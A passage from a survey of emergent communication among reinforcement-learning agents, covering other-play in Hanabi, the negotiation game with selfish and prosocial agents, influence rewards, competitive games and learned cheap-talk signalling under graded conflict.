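Hu and colleagues turned this into a training method called other-play. The designer first lists the ways of relabelling the game that leave it unchanged, such as swapping two levers that pay the same. Ordinary training looks for a pair of strategies, π₁ and π₂, that gives the highest expected reward *J*(π₁, π₂). Other-play applies a random relabelling φ to one of the two and maximises the average,

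E[*J*(π₁, φ(π₂))].

A strategy that depends on an arbitrary choice now does badly, because the partner will often have chosen differently. With the levers, the method picks the one that gives a reward of 0.9.

The main test used Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. Players give each other hints about colours and numbers, and try to play the cards in order for a maximum of 25 points. The five colours are interchangeable, so Hu and colleagues shuffled them independently for each agent during training. They trained twelve agents by each method, then compared each agent's scores with its training partner to its scores with agents from other runs.

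| Training method | With its own partner | With agents from other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Ordinary, with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Extra task, with other-play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The extra task was to predict whether a card was safe to play or discard, which encouraged agents to rely on what the hints literally revealed. Without this task or other-play, an agent might use a hint about one colour to mean "discard your first card", while an agent from another training run took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

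Other-play also helped with human partners. Twenty members of a board game club averaged 15.75 points with the best other-play agent and 9.15 with a leading agent trained in the ordinary way. With the same deck of cards, the other-play agent scored higher in 15 of the 20 comparisons and lower in three.

The agents in these experiments had identical rewards. Hu and colleagues also assume that the game, including the shared reward, is common knowledge. This assumption is close to the strongest of the three senses of shared intent, but it still does not give two agents that have never trained together a shared protocol.

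Other-play cannot supply an arbitrary code. In Lewis's two-state game, swapping the two symbols leaves everything unchanged, so an agent trained by other-play would face a partner using the opposite code half the time. It would earn 0.5 on average, the same as by guessing. Hanabi is different because its rules give hints a meaning, since naming a colour reveals which cards have it. Strangers could also coordinate in a version of the two-state game where sending one symbol carried a slightly larger penalty and one state was rarer. Using that symbol for the rarer state would reduce the average penalty for both, and each could work that out alone.

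Even when the rules give agents some basis for coordinating, several strategies may be equally good. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, proved that other-play is not optimal for the problem it was meant to solve, because it can leave two agents with equally good strategies that don't work together. Hu and colleagues had found an example in Hanabi, where one of their agents used a hint about any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Shuffling the colours does not remove this convention, because it treats them all alike, but a partner from another training run would not know it. Treutlein and colleagues showed that a fixed rule for breaking ties makes other-play optimal, but conceded that the research had set out to avoid arbitrary rules of this kind.

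These failures would be easier to repair if the codes differed only in their labels, as the two codes in Lewis's game do, because a short list of equivalents would then let any two agents communicate. *Emergence, Not Bandwidth* (2026) tested this with agents that used messages to steer a vehicle towards a goal. Its theory implied that the best protocols would be relabelled versions of one another. The experiment paired agents from 25 separate training runs in all 600 possible ways, but no relabelling that the researchers could construct made the codes compatible. The theory applies to the best possible protocols, and the learned ones were not that good. Each message also mixed two kinds of content, roughly where the goal was and which way to steer, so the codes had no simple list of meanings to match.

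### Reading a code from outside

*Decoding Communications with Partial Information* (Cope and McBurney, 2025) considers a newcomer watching a sender and a receiver. The newcomer sees the messages and the receiver's movements, but not what the sender saw. It assumes that both agents act optimally for a shared reward, and uses the receiver's behaviour to infer what the message meant.

In their example, the sender knows which square of a grid is the goal, and the receiver has to get there as quickly as possible. Suppose that on a four-by-four grid, the receiver moves right, right and up after a certain message. An efficient receiver would not walk into a wall or away from the goal, so it must have started in one of the two left-hand columns, and the goal must be in the two right-hand columns and the top three rows. That leaves six of the sixteen squares. If the receiver later moves up twice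 after the same message, the goal must also be in the top two rows, which leaves four squares. More observations can narrow the meaning further.

Cope and McBurney trained a neural network to make this kind of inference on a grid of 25 squares. It identified the goal exactly for 12 of the 25 messages, came within one step for another 12, and came within two steps for the last. The conditions were favourable because the researchers assigned one message to each square instead of letting a code emerge, and because the receiver followed the same strategy that the decoder used to interpret its movements. When several routes to a goal were equally good, a decoder that expected the wrong route could infer the wrong goal.

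In this work, the observer makes the shared-intent assumption, and the quality of the decoding depends on whether that assumption is true. If the sender were an enemy that named the wrong square, a trusting receiver would walk efficiently to that square. The observer would correctly learn what the message led the receiver to do but be wrong about what the sender had seen.

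## Self-interested agents in the negotiation game, 2018 to 2021

If agents need a shared reward to communicate, removing it should prevent communication. Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, tested this with pairs of neural networks that bargained over a pile of fruit and vegetables. Pairs that learned from the sum of their rewards gave meaning to arbitrary symbols, but selfish pairs did not. Cao and colleagues took this to suggest that "cooperation is necessary for language to emerge". In 2021, Noukhovitch and colleagues trained selfish agents on the same game and disputed that interpretation, attributing the agents' failure to communicate to a different cause.

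### Bargaining over peppers and cherries

Each game starts with up to five each of peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each agent assigns a value from 0 to 10 to each type of item and cannot see the other's values. The agents take turns either accepting the other's latest proposal, which ends the game, or making a new one by stating how many of each type they would keep. Both earn nothing if they run out of turns or if the accepted proposal includes more items than there are.

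In one game between trained selfish agents, the pile held five peppers, five cherries and one strawberry. The first agent valued them at 8, 7 and 1 points each, and the second at 8, 3 and 2. After both made some overambitious proposals, the second agent asked for four peppers and one cherry. That split gives the first agent 37 points and the second 35, a total of 72. The most they could have earned together was 77, with all the cherries going to the first agent and the strawberry to the second.

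The agents had two possible channels, and the experimenters could open either, both or neither. The proposal channel showed each agent's proposals to the other. The cheap-talk channel carried up to six symbols from a set of 11, which had no meaning at the start. Agents made proposals whether or not the proposal channel was open, and an accepted proposal was binding and decided the split. When the channel was closed, an agent accepted a proposal without seeing its terms.

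Cao and colleagues trained pairs of selfish agents, which each earned the value of their own items, and pairs they called prosocial, in which both agents earned the combined value of the two agents' items. They trained each kind of pair from 20 random starting points, on 500,000 batches of 128 games. In the main version of the game, the turn limit varied between four and ten. With a fixed limit of ten, the agent that moves first can wait until the ninth turn and then make a greedy offer, which its partner must accept or get nothing.

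The next table gives each pair's joint reward as a share of the most it could have earned.

| Open channels | Selfish, varying limit | Summed rewards, varying limit | Selfish, ten turns | Summed rewards, ten turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.23 | 0.85 |
| Cheap talk | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| Cheap talk and proposals | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.96 |

Under the varying limit, cheap talk did not help selfish agents. Most of their messages repeated a single symbol, and they proposed to keep the whole pile on every turn. They bargained much better when they could see each other's proposals.

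Cao and colleagues also trained a probe, a separate network, to infer the agents' private values from their messages and the contents of the pile. For pairs with summed rewards, it got 81% of the second agent's values right but only 26% of the first agent's. In these pairs, the second agent reported its values and the first compared them with its own to find the best division. For selfish pairs, the probe scored 21% and 25%, barely better than the 20% it got without the messages or the pile.

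### How much the talk added

The probe is good evidence that the agents with summed rewards communicated. But communicating raised their score only from 0.95 to 0.99, a small gain on which to base the conclusion that language needs cooperation. Changing the reward had a much larger effect, raising the score from 0.77 to 0.95 without any channel.

The rules of the game explain why messages could add so little. Each value is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 10, so giving each item to whoever values it more yields 6.82 points per item on average. An agent that knows only its own values can keep the types it values at 5 or more and give away the rest, which yields 6.36 points, or about 93% of the maximum. If one agent takes everything, the average is 5 points, or about 73%. The silent pairs scored close to the first percentage with summed rewards and close to the second without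 them.

In one published transcript, two agents that shared a summed reward were dividing four peppers, five cherries and a strawberry. The first agent valued the strawberry at 9 and first proposed to keep it. It gave the strawberry up after a message from the second agent, which valued it at 10. The joint reward rose by only one point, from 72 to 73.

Even without a channel, paired agents could influence each other. An agent could refuse a hidden proposal and have its own accepted instead, so its values could affect whose proposal decided the split. Lazaridou and Baroni note that agents in this game and others can pass information through the number of turns they take, whatever they say. The score of 0.95 may therefore partly reflect communication.

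The negative result for selfish agents is harder to interpret. One learning method failed in one game, which cannot establish that cooperation is necessary for communication to emerge. Cao and colleagues suspected that their agents failed partly because they remembered nothing from one game to the next, so a liar risked no later punishment. They also cited Crawford and Sobel for the view that agents should not be expected to communicate once their interests diverge by a finite amount, although Crawford and Sobel's theorem allows coarse messages until the divergence is large. They cited Nowak and Krakauer as well, whose model assumes a shared reward.

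### A silence that pays

Noukhovitch and colleagues could not reproduce the cheap-talk result for selfish agents. In their runs, one of the two agents took nearly everything without any communication. When they let agents mask the proposal channel, the dominant agent learned to hide its proposals. After they slightly changed how the game ends, selfish agents did communicate.

These results suggest that the agents stayed silent because one of them benefited from silence, not because they failed to learn. An agent that already gets nearly the whole pile can only lose by giving its partner something to bargain with, so its best policy is to hide its proposals. If the learners had been too weak to find a protocol, neither would have had a reason to prefer a closed channel to an open one. A small change to the payoffs probably would not have helped. Noukhovitch and colleagues concluded that both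 agents must benefit before communication emerges in this game, and here only the weaker agent stood to gain from it.

Under the rules of the original experiment, when cheap talk is the only open channel, an agent accepts proposals without seeing them, so a generous proposal is no more likely to be accepted than a greedy one. A selfish agent's best proposal is therefore to keep every item it values, whatever its partner has said, and the partner gains nothing by describing its own values, even perfectly. The two could still trade, since each may want items the other doesn't, but neither can tell whether the other has kept its side of the bargain. Agents rewarded with the sum of both scores don't face this problem, because each wants every item to go to whichever agent values it more.

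One figure in the table seems to contradict this. With a fixed limit of ten turns, cheap talk raised the selfish agents' score from 0.23 to 0.74. The silent pairs must often have failed to make a valid deal, because 0.23 is far below what a pair earns when one agent takes everything. *Emergent Communication*, an online introduction to the field, explains that a higher reward with a channel than without one is a sure sign of informative messages in a cooperative game, but less clearly so in a competitive one. Here the symbols may have raised the score without revealing anything about values, simply by showing that the game was under way. The networks received only the pile, their own values and the other agent's latest message or proposal, so with both channels closed their input was the same every turn.

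The 2021 reply leaves some questions open. The selfish agents that Cao and colleagues trained took turns at getting the whole pile as training went on, whereas in the reproduction one agent stayed on top, so part of what each group saw may depend on the details of training. The dominant agent hid its proposals, which are binding, and that alone does not explain why free symbols stayed meaningless. Changing the ending also changes the players' incentives. The modified game shows that selfish learners can communicate when both gain, but not how much each must gain. (Noukhovitch and colleagues approached that question with a separate game, in which the sender and the receiver aim for different points on a circle.)

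The negotiation game also does not separate the difficulty of inventing a code from the difficulty of trusting one. Agents that already have a language face only the second difficulty. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), a negotiation study with language models, reports that cheap talk raised joint efficiency under competitive conditions from 18.0% to 63.2%.

After the reply, *Over-communicate no more* (2022) still cited the 2018 experiment for the claim that selfish agents do not learn to use cheap talk effectively.

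### Knowing whom one is dealing with

Cao and colleagues also ran an experiment that bears on beliefs about a partner's aims. They trained one agent against a community of ten, in which either one or five members had summed rewards and the rest were selfish. In some runs, the agent could read a name tag on each member.

Selfish agents exploited prosocial partners, which were trained on summed rewards, and did so more successfully when they could tell which partner they faced. With only the proposal channel open and a single prosocial partner in the community, name tags raised a selfish first mover's score against that partner from 0.81 to 0.96 of the maximum possible. The networks' internal representations of their partners also clustered by reward scheme, a distinction the agents had learned only from how their partners bargained.

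Knowing that a partner shared their aim did not encourage agents to communicate. A shared-reward agent and its prosocial partners developed a working code in only one set-up, which had no name tags. Cao and colleagues suspect that agents with name tags ignored the messages because they could identify cooperative partners without them. If so, knowing that a partner shared their aim made communication less likely, because the messages gave agents less new information.

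### Paying agents to influence each other

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) reported a second negative result for selfish agents, along with a remedy, in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used two games in which each of five agents earns a point for every apple it collects. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, and an agent cannot pick apples while cleaning. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly when fewer are left nearby, so greedy picking depletes the orchard. Each agent has an incentive to leave the cleaning or the restraint to others, but all do better if everybody cooperates.

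At every step, each agent could also send a symbol that the other four received at the next step. When the agents learned what to send only from their own apples, the symbols had almost no relation to what the others did next. Jaques and colleagues therefore paid senders for changing the receivers' behaviour. If a receiver takes action *a* with probability *p*(*a*|*m*) after message *m*, and with probability *p*(*a*) when one averages over the messages the sender might have sent in that situation, the payment is

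*c* = Σ *p*(*a*|*m*) log₂ [ *p*(*a*|*m*) / *p*(*a*) ],

where the sum runs over the receiver's possible actions. With several receivers, the sender earns the total. If a receiver ignores the message, the two probabilities are equal and the payment is zero. Suppose instead that the sender uses two symbols equally often, and that the receiver turns left 90% of the time after one and 10% of the time after the other. It then turns left half the time on average, and each message earns the sender 0.53.

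With this reward, the agents learned faster and collectively gathered more apples for most of training than agents with cheap talk alone. Their final collective score was 166 in Cleanup and 951 in Harvest, compared with 89 and 485 for ordinary learners without a channel. But the symbols may not account for all of the improvement. In a version without a channel, where agents earned the reward by influencing others through their visible actions, the scores were higher, at 190 and 1,073. One agent in that version moved only when it was going after an apple, so the others could tell from its movements whether there were apples beyond their view.

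Jaques and colleagues argue that an influential message must help its receiver, because receivers in their experiment learn how to act only from the apples they collect themselves and can ignore messages that don't lead to any. As evidence, they report that agents that were influenced more also collected more apples, with correlations of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest across 100 training conditions. These correlations are suggestive, but agents that learn well for other reasons might both heed messages and find apples. The link between messages and receivers' actions is also strong only at steps where influence was at least average, and the experimenters chose those steps by how much the messages had changed the receivers' behaviour.

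The influence reward also changes the sender's objective. In a simple test, one agent had an endless supply of apples while another was trapped in a box. When the first agent was rewarded only for the apples it collected, it never opened the box. With the influence reward added, it opened the box in 88% of runs, because it was rewarded for changing the other agent's behaviour even though it gained no apples.

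The two-state game with opposed interests shows how an influence bonus affects communication. The sender earns 1 when the receiver's action fails to match the state. Suppose it also earns a bonus β for each unit of influence, and that the receiver trusts its messages completely. A truthful message then earns the sender β, and a lie earns it 1 + β, because a lie moves the receiver just as far. The bonus gives the sender a reason to want its messages heeded, but it still gains 1 by lying, as it did without the bonus. If the bonus is the sender's only reward, truth and lies both earn β, so the sender has no motive to deceive and an honest protocol becomes an equilibrium.

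Jaques and colleagues did something similar in Cleanup. In the setting that worked best, the part of the network that chose messages received no reward for apples. Without that reward, it had no conflicting interests, so the setting's success does not show that a sender with such interests will inform a receiver. In Harvest, the messages still earned the ordinary reward as well as the reward for influence. Jaques and colleagues recognise that honesty there may depend on repeated contact, because a sender that keeps lying to the same receivers loses its influence over them. A sender that meets each receiver only once does not risk that loss. Eccles and colleagues tried a similar reward on the digit task and found that it does not fix every failure to communicate.

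Giving agents a shared reward in these games also had a drawback. When each agent was rewarded for its own apples plus a fraction of everyone else's, the group collected more apples, but very unequally. In Cleanup, every solution with a collective score above 20 left at least one agent with no positive reward of its own. A designer can create a common aim this way, but that aim may not be in every agent's interest, judged by the apples each one gets.

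### Predators that compete for prey

Other researchers had meanwhile reported communication in competitive games. Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar (2018), in *Learning when to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks*, trained predators to search a grid for prey that stays still. Each agent can send the others its network's internal state, a list of numbers that depends on what it has seen. It also learns a gate that controls whether it sends this list or nothing at each step.

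A predator loses 0.05 points per step until it finds the prey. After that, its reward per step depends on how many predators, *n*, have reached the same spot:

| Version | Reward per step at the prey |
|---|---|
| Cooperative | 0.05 × *n* |
| Mixed | 0.05 |
| Competitive | 0.05 / *n* |

The prey earns 0.05 per step until a predator reaches it, and nothing afterwards. In all three versions it learned to keep its gate closed, since sending its internal state would have helped the predators find it. Predators in the cooperative version communicated almost all the time. In the competitive version they rarely did, and mostly before reaching the prey. Singh and colleagues conclude that agents learn to communicate when it benefits them.

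The prey's silence is convincing and resembles that of the dominant agent in the negotiation game. The competing predators are weaker evidence for communication between rivals, because their interests overlap a good deal. When a second predator reaches the prey, the first one's reward falls from 0.05 to 0.025 per step, but the second one's rises from −0.05 to 0.025, so their combined reward rises from 0 to 0.05. Before any predator has found the prey, none of them knows which will be first, and sharing information can shorten the search for all of them. Singh and colleagues say that this version is not fully adversarial.

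The training method pushes the predators further towards cooperation. All the agents share parameters, so one predator cannot learn to listen without sending while the others keep sending. As in Foerster and colleagues' gradient method, corrections can also pass from a receiver back into what the sender transmits, so the content of a message partly reflects what the receiver needs. When the gate is open, an agent sends its internal state, so it has much less room to lie than if it chose symbols freely.

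These experiments do show that agents can learn to communicate from separate rewards. In another of the games, cars that see only their own position have to cross a junction, and each loses 10 points in a collision. On the medium-sized road layout, about 3% of runs were free of collisions without communication. With communication, 89% were when each car learned from its own reward, compared with 54% when all the cars learned from the group's average, which makes it hard to tell which car caused a crash. The cars with separate rewards were self-interested in that each learned only from its own reward, but they could all gain by avoiding each other.

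### Teams that compete with teams

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *On Emergent Communication in Competitive Multi-Agent Teams*, placed the competition between pairs. In each team, one agent sees an object with a colour, a shape and a style. Its teammate has to name two of these three properties, and finds them out by exchanging symbols with it over several rounds. Teammates always receive the same reward. With *R* as the basic unit, the competing teams earn:

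| | Team 2 right | Team 2 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Team 1 right | *R*, *R* | *R*, −100*R* |
| Team 1 wrong | −100*R*, *R* | −10*R*, −10*R* |

The researchers could also let each team overhear the other's conversation or see the other's task during training, but they removed this information for testing. They stopped each run when one team answered every training question correctly, and counted that team as the winner.

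Winning teams did well on combinations of properties they had not seen in training. With competitive rewards and overhearing, they were right 78% of the time, compared with 46% for a single team trained alone. Part of the difference comes from having two teams to choose from, since the better of two teams trained separately was right 58% of the time. Competitive rewards without overhearing gave 69%, but the results varied so much across the ten runs of each kind that the gap between 58% and 69% could easily be due to chance.

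The useful messages in this experiment passed between teammates with identical rewards, so the experiment does not test whether rivals can communicate. The conflict between the teams is also limited. A team that answers correctly earns *R* whatever its rival does. A team benefits from its rival's mistakes only when it is also wrong, because it then loses 10*R* instead of 100*R*. As a team approaches perfect accuracy, it has less to gain from its rival's mistakes.

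Overhearing carried information from one rival to another, and it helped. But the agents had no way to keep their conversations private, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have chosen to share them. Liang and colleagues describe the losing team as an "auxiliary" team that boosts the winner's performance at its own expense. In the version with the best results, the losing team was right on only 28% of the new combinations.

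## Learning to signal at graded levels of conflict, 2021 to 2026

Comparing selfish agents with agents that share a reward tests only two levels of conflict. Crawford and Sobel's theorem covers the range in between, where messages should become coarser as the sender's and receiver's interests diverge. Three studies published between 2021 and 2026 set the level of conflict with a single number and let agents learn at several levels. In all three, agents with partly conflicting rewards learned to communicate. The results differ on whether learners can do better than the best equilibrium.

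### Two targets on a circle

Noukhovitch and colleagues, who had also re-examined the negotiation game, designed a game played on a circle. The sender's target is a random point, and the receiver's target lies *b* degrees further around it. The sender sees its own target and sends one symbol from a vocabulary of 64, 128 or 256. The receiver sees only the symbol and picks a point on the circle. Each agent's loss is the angle between that point and its own target.

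At *b* = 0° the two agents want the same thing. At *b* = 180° the conflict is total, because every step towards one target is a step away from the other and the losses always add up to 180°. In between, the agents can reduce their combined loss. At *b* = 60°, for example, the losses add up to 60° if the receiver names any point on the short arc between the targets. A receiver that learns nothing from the symbol can only guess, so each agent's expected loss is 90°, whatever the bias. Since the agents have no other way to influence each other, an average loss below 90° for either one is evidence that the symbols carry information.

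Both agents were small neural networks, and each learned only from its own loss. The sender learned by trial and error. Noukhovitch and colleagues did not pass it gradients from the receiver, because this would have let it train through its opponent's network. They tested seven biases, 30° apart.

The lowest combined loss the agents could achieve rose with the bias. At 120° they transferred negligible information, and did so erratically. At 180° the symbols carried no information once the early instability had passed.

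A calculation suggests why communication fades where it does. If the sender reports which 30° arc contains its target, the receiver does best to aim past the middle of that arc by the bias, *b*, and loses 7.5° on average. The sender loses *b* on average for any bias from 15° to 165°. Without communication it would lose 90° on average, so it gains from being understood only if *b* is below 90°.

These codes are not equilibria of the kind Crawford and Sobel described. On the circle, their condition on neighbouring intervals would require each arc to be 4*b* shorter than the one before it, including the first arc relative to the last, which is impossible for any bias between 0° and 180°. The networks still passed on information, and Noukhovitch and colleagues mention that their agents generally never settled on one policy, although their losses stayed low.

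### Receivers that read too much

In another set of runs, the sender sent numbers instead of symbols. Its network chose the centre and spread of a bell curve, and the program drew each message from that curve. These messages seemed to work better than symbols when judged by combined losses. But at biases of 120° and 150°, receivers in the best runs came close to their own targets, while senders usually lost about as much as the bias, which is more than the 90° they would have lost if their messages had been meaningless.

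Noukhovitch and colleagues call this manipulation. Following research on animal signals, they count a transfer of information as communication only if both agents do better than they would without it. Earlier measures, such as how strongly messages influence a receiver's actions, cannot distinguish manipulation from communication, because a message that gives the sender away may influence the receiver as much as one that helps both agents.

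In Cai and Wang's laboratory games, senders had profited at the expense of trusting receivers, whereas here the receivers profited. Unlike the feeding robots, which gave away the food's location by crowding around it, these senders could have hidden what they knew by sending the same number every time, or by widening the bell curve until their messages were mostly noise. In runs reported in an appendix to the paper, the network set the logarithm of the spread instead of the spread itself. Most of the manipulation disappeared, and the best runs divided the losses fairly evenly even at 120°. The change made the spread easier to adjust by trial and error without affecting anyone's incentives, so the original senders had probably lost out because they learned badly.

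The appendix also weakens the evidence for a limit at 120°. Overall performance at 120° and 150° improved considerably when the senders learned better, so some of the failure at high conflict may come from the learning method rather than the game.

### The best of 100 settings

For each bias, Noukhovitch and colleagues tried 100 random combinations of learning rates, network sizes and other settings, and their main results come from the best one. Each result is an average over five runs, which reduces the effect of chance. But because the results come from the best of 100 combinations, they show that agents can communicate at a given level of conflict, not that they usually will.

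The search also selected settings to reduce the sender's and receiver's combined loss, although each agent was rewarded separately. It drew the two agents' settings independently, with learning rates that could differ by a factor of up to 100, so it could favour pairs in which one agent adapts much more slowly than the other. The experiment therefore included a shared aim in the limited sense that the researchers' choice of settings favoured joint success.

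Combined loss does not distinguish sharing from exploitation either. At *b* = 60°, losses of 0° and 60° have the same total as losses of 30° each. Noukhovitch and colleagues therefore recommend choosing settings by the sum of squared losses, which is 3,600 for the uneven split and 1,800 for the even one. This makes manipulation less likely to be counted as success, but it also makes the search favor fair outcomes.

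Their plots of all 100 settings are better evidence of what usually happens. With symbols, the losses were fairly balanced throughout, though the receiver usually did somewhat better and some runs at 120° and 150° showed manipulation. With numbers, the receiver dominated in most settings, and the sender's loss tended to exceed the receiver's by about *b*.

The choice of test targets could have made the selected runs look better than they were. The paper gives the targets as 100 evenly spaced points between 0° and 180°, which is only half of the circle. If this is not a misprint, a receiver that ignored every symbol could beat the 90° baseline by luck. At *b* = 60°, for instance, always answering 120° would give both agents an average loss of 50°. Such luck is unlikely to explain the main result, however, because the best runs at *b* = 120° barely improved on guessing, even though a lucky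 constant answer could have cut both losses to 65°.

### Two simple learners in the 1982 game

In *Cheap Talking Algorithms* (2024, first circulated in 2023), Condorelli and Furlan returned to Crawford and Sobel's game, for which the best equilibrium is known. The truth is one of six equally likely values, 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. The sender has six messages, and the receiver has eleven actions, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The losses are the same squared distances as in the 1982 model, and *b* is again the sender's bias.

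Instead of a neural network, each agent has a table of estimates. The sender's table has an entry for every combination of state and message, and the receiver's has one for every combination of message and action. After each round, an agent changes only the entry it has just used, by the rule

*Q* ← *Q* + α(*r* − *Q*),

where *Q* is the estimate, *r* is the reward and α, the learning rate, is 0.1. Suppose that *b* = 0.1, the truth is 0.4 and the receiver chooses 0.5. The sender gets exactly what it wants, so its reward is 0. If its estimate for that message was −0.05, the new estimate is −0.045. The receiver is off by 0.1, so its reward is −0.01, and an estimate of −0.03 rises to −0.028.

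An agent picks each option with a probability proportional to *e*^(*Q*/τ), where *Q* is its estimate for that option and τ is the temperature. The temperature starts at 0.1 and falls gradually towards zero, so the agents experiment a great deal at first and hardly at all by the end. With two options whose estimates are −0.01 and −0.05, the agent picks the better one 60% of the time at the starting temperature, and 98% of the time after about 460,000 rounds, when the temperature has fallen to 0.01.

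The agents remember earlier rounds only through these estimates, so neither can punish a lie or build a reputation, and any honesty must benefit the honest agent within a single round. Condorelli and Furlan chose this design to represent learning in a large population whose members meet anonymously.

Condorelli and Furlan ran 1,000 simulations at each of 101 biases from 0 to 0.5. In every simulation, both agents' behaviour eventually stopped changing, but agents that have stopped experimenting tend to do this whether or not their strategies are good. Condorelli and Furlan also checked whether either agent could gain by switching strategies, and in most runs neither could. The exceptions were close to two levels of bias, the one at which full honesty stops being an equilibrium and the one above which babbling is the only equilibrium. Even there, the average gain from switching was at most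 about 0.00085.

The partition condition from the 1982 theorem, adapted to six separate values, gives the best equilibrium at each bias:

| Bias *b* | Groups of states that share a message | Receiver's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1 | Each state separate | 0 |
| 0.1 to 0.15 | 0; 0.2 and 0.4; 0.6 to 1 | 0.017 |
| 0.15 to 0.2 | 0 and 0.2; 0.4 to 1 | 0.037 |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 0; 0.2 to 1 | 0.067 |
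| Above 0.3 | All states together | 0.117 |

For *b* between 0.1 and 0.3, where full honesty is not an equilibrium but some informative equilibrium exists, the learners ended up at either the most informative equilibrium or the next most informative. Condorelli and Furlan found that they tended to settle on the less informative one as the sender became nearly indifferent between the two. For example, at *b* = 0.14, a sender in state 0 wants an action of 0.14. In the best equilibrium, the honest message leads to an action of 0 and a loss of 0.0196, while the next message up leads to an action of 0.3 and a loss of 0.0256. Because these losses are so close, a sender choosing between the two messages at a temperature of 0.01 would still pick the worse one about a third of the time, so the agents can easily lose the distinction while they are still experimenting.

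Learners did less well when the bias was below 0.1. Full honesty is an equilibrium in that range, but they reached it only when the bias was nearly zero. As the bias rose, they settled on less and less informative equilibria, and by about 0.05 they were using the three-group code that is the best equilibrium just above 0.1. Learners came closer to the best equilibrium when they experimented more.

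Giving the senders nine messages for six states made no real difference, and they learned to avoid the redundant ones. With only three messages, the agents tended to settle on the most informative equilibrium that three messages allow. The main results also held with three or nine states and with other loss functions, although behaviour was noisier with nine states. In one variation, with unequally likely states, the receiver sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the messages, and Condorelli and Furlan had no convincing explanation.

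These agents started with random tables and had separate rewards and no beliefs about each other's aims. When the conflict was moderate, they still found codes about as informative as the theorem allows. Condorelli and Furlan acknowledge that the agents are not a good model of people, who usually communicate more than the best equilibrium predicts.

### A sender that learns and a receiver that knows its code

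In *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026), only the sender learns. The example is a rental platform such as Airbnb, whose algorithm suggests a price to a host each day and learns from what the host then charges. The sender uses Q-learning, which in this game amounts to the update rule above. The receiver knows how often the sender currently uses each message in each state, and always chooses the average state that the message implies. It does not try to influence what the sender learns, because any one host is a tiny part of the algorithm's experience.

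When interests are aligned, babbling does not last. Suppose the sender happens to use one message slightly more often when the true state is 0.2. The receiver's response to that message moves slightly towards 0.2, which makes the message more rewarding in that state, so the sender uses it there even more often. The message also becomes less rewarding in states far from 0.2, so the sender uses it less in those states. The urn learners escaped babbling through much the same process.

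Calvano and colleagues proved that a code can last under these conditions only if it meets three requirements:

- States that share a message must be neighbours, with no gaps between them.
- The middle state must have a message to itself. The sender occasionally sends messages at random, so the receiver answers an otherwise unused message with 0.5, the overall average. If the middle state does not already get that response, the sender will learn to use the unused message there.
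- Neighbouring groups can differ in size by at most one state. Otherwise, a sender at the edge of the larger group would prefer the smaller group's message.

The baseline has 21 states. The worst code that meets these requirements puts the middle state in a group by itself and divides the ten states on each side into groups of one, two, three and four. With this code, the receiver's expected loss is about 0.0018, compared with 0.0917 under babbling. Any stable outcome therefore achieves at least 98% of the improvement over babbling that perfect honesty would bring. This minimum approaches 100% as the number of states grows.

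The figure overstates how exact the code is. In the worst case, only three of the 21 states have their own message. The receiver loses little because states that share a message are close together.

The simulation results match the theorem. In 1,000 runs that began with babbling, the sender got between 98.0% and 99.5% of the possible gain. Another 1,000 runs began with perfect honesty and ended between 98.5% and 99.7%. None ended with perfect honesty, even though both sides would have preferred it.

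Early experimentation explains this loss. Suppose the sender is honest 80% of the time and otherwise sends a random message. When the receiver sees the message for 0.1, it should choose 0.18 to allow for the chance that the message was random. The message for 0 leads the receiver to choose exactly 0.1, so a sender whose state is 0.1 does better by sending that message. Such exaggeration merges states near both ends of the scale. The merged code is still an equilibrium once experimentation becomes rare, so it can persist. In the simulations, reducing experimentation very slowly nearly always led to full honesty.

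### An escalator of exaggeration

Calvano and colleagues proved that no code is stable when the sender's bias exceeds half the gap between neighbouring states, even if the code is an equilibrium for rational players. Their proof considers two cases. In the first, the code leaves some messages unused. The receiver sees these messages only when the sender is experimenting, so it responds to them with 0.5. For example, the equilibrium for *b* = 0.1 that splits the scale at 0.3 produces actions of 0.15 and 0.65. A sender whose state is 0.4 does best with an action of 0.5 but gets 0.65, so it learns to use an unused message and the code breaks down.

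In the second case, the sender uses every message, so some are synonyms. If the sender happens to use one synonym relatively more often in some states than in others, the receiver starts to infer different things from the two, and further learning enlarges the difference. They also proved that the sender could settle only on a code close to an equilibrium. It cannot settle on any of these codes, so it never settles.

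In simulations with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, its behaviour turned into a regular cycle. States near the top of the scale shared one or a few messages, and this part of the code stayed put. Below them, the code was close to full honesty at any moment but kept changing:

1. Each lower state has a message that identifies it fairly well. With *b* = 0.1, a sender in state 0.1 wants an action of 0.2, so it learns to use the message for 0.2.
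2. The receiver knows that the message now comes from both states, and answers it with 0.15 instead of 0.2.
3. A sender in state 0.2 wants 0.3 and gets only 0.15, so it moves to a message from further up the scale. Other states are doing the same.
4. In time, the message that the lowest state used to send has no regular user. The sender transmits it only when experimenting, and the receiver's response to it drifts to 0.5.
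5. A response of 0.5 suits states a little below the middle. They adopt the abandoned message and so separate themselves from the lower states that had been copying them. The sequence then begins again.

Every move in this cycle is an attempt to get a higher action than the truth warrants, yet on average the sender and receiver both do better than in the best static equilibrium. The receiver always adjusts for the sender's current code, so the sender's expected loss exceeds the receiver's by *b*², just as it does in equilibrium. The sender therefore gains nothing on average by exaggerating, but a more informative code reduces both losses equally.

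In the continuous version of the game with *b* = 0.1, the best equilibrium leaves the receiver with an expected loss of 0.031 and the sender with 0.041. A code that revealed everything would reduce these losses sharply, to 0 and 0.01. For each of the two biases, Calvano and colleagues report average payoffs over 1,000 runs that are well above the best equilibrium's. Both sides gain, so this counts as communication by the standard Noukhovitch and colleagues proposed.

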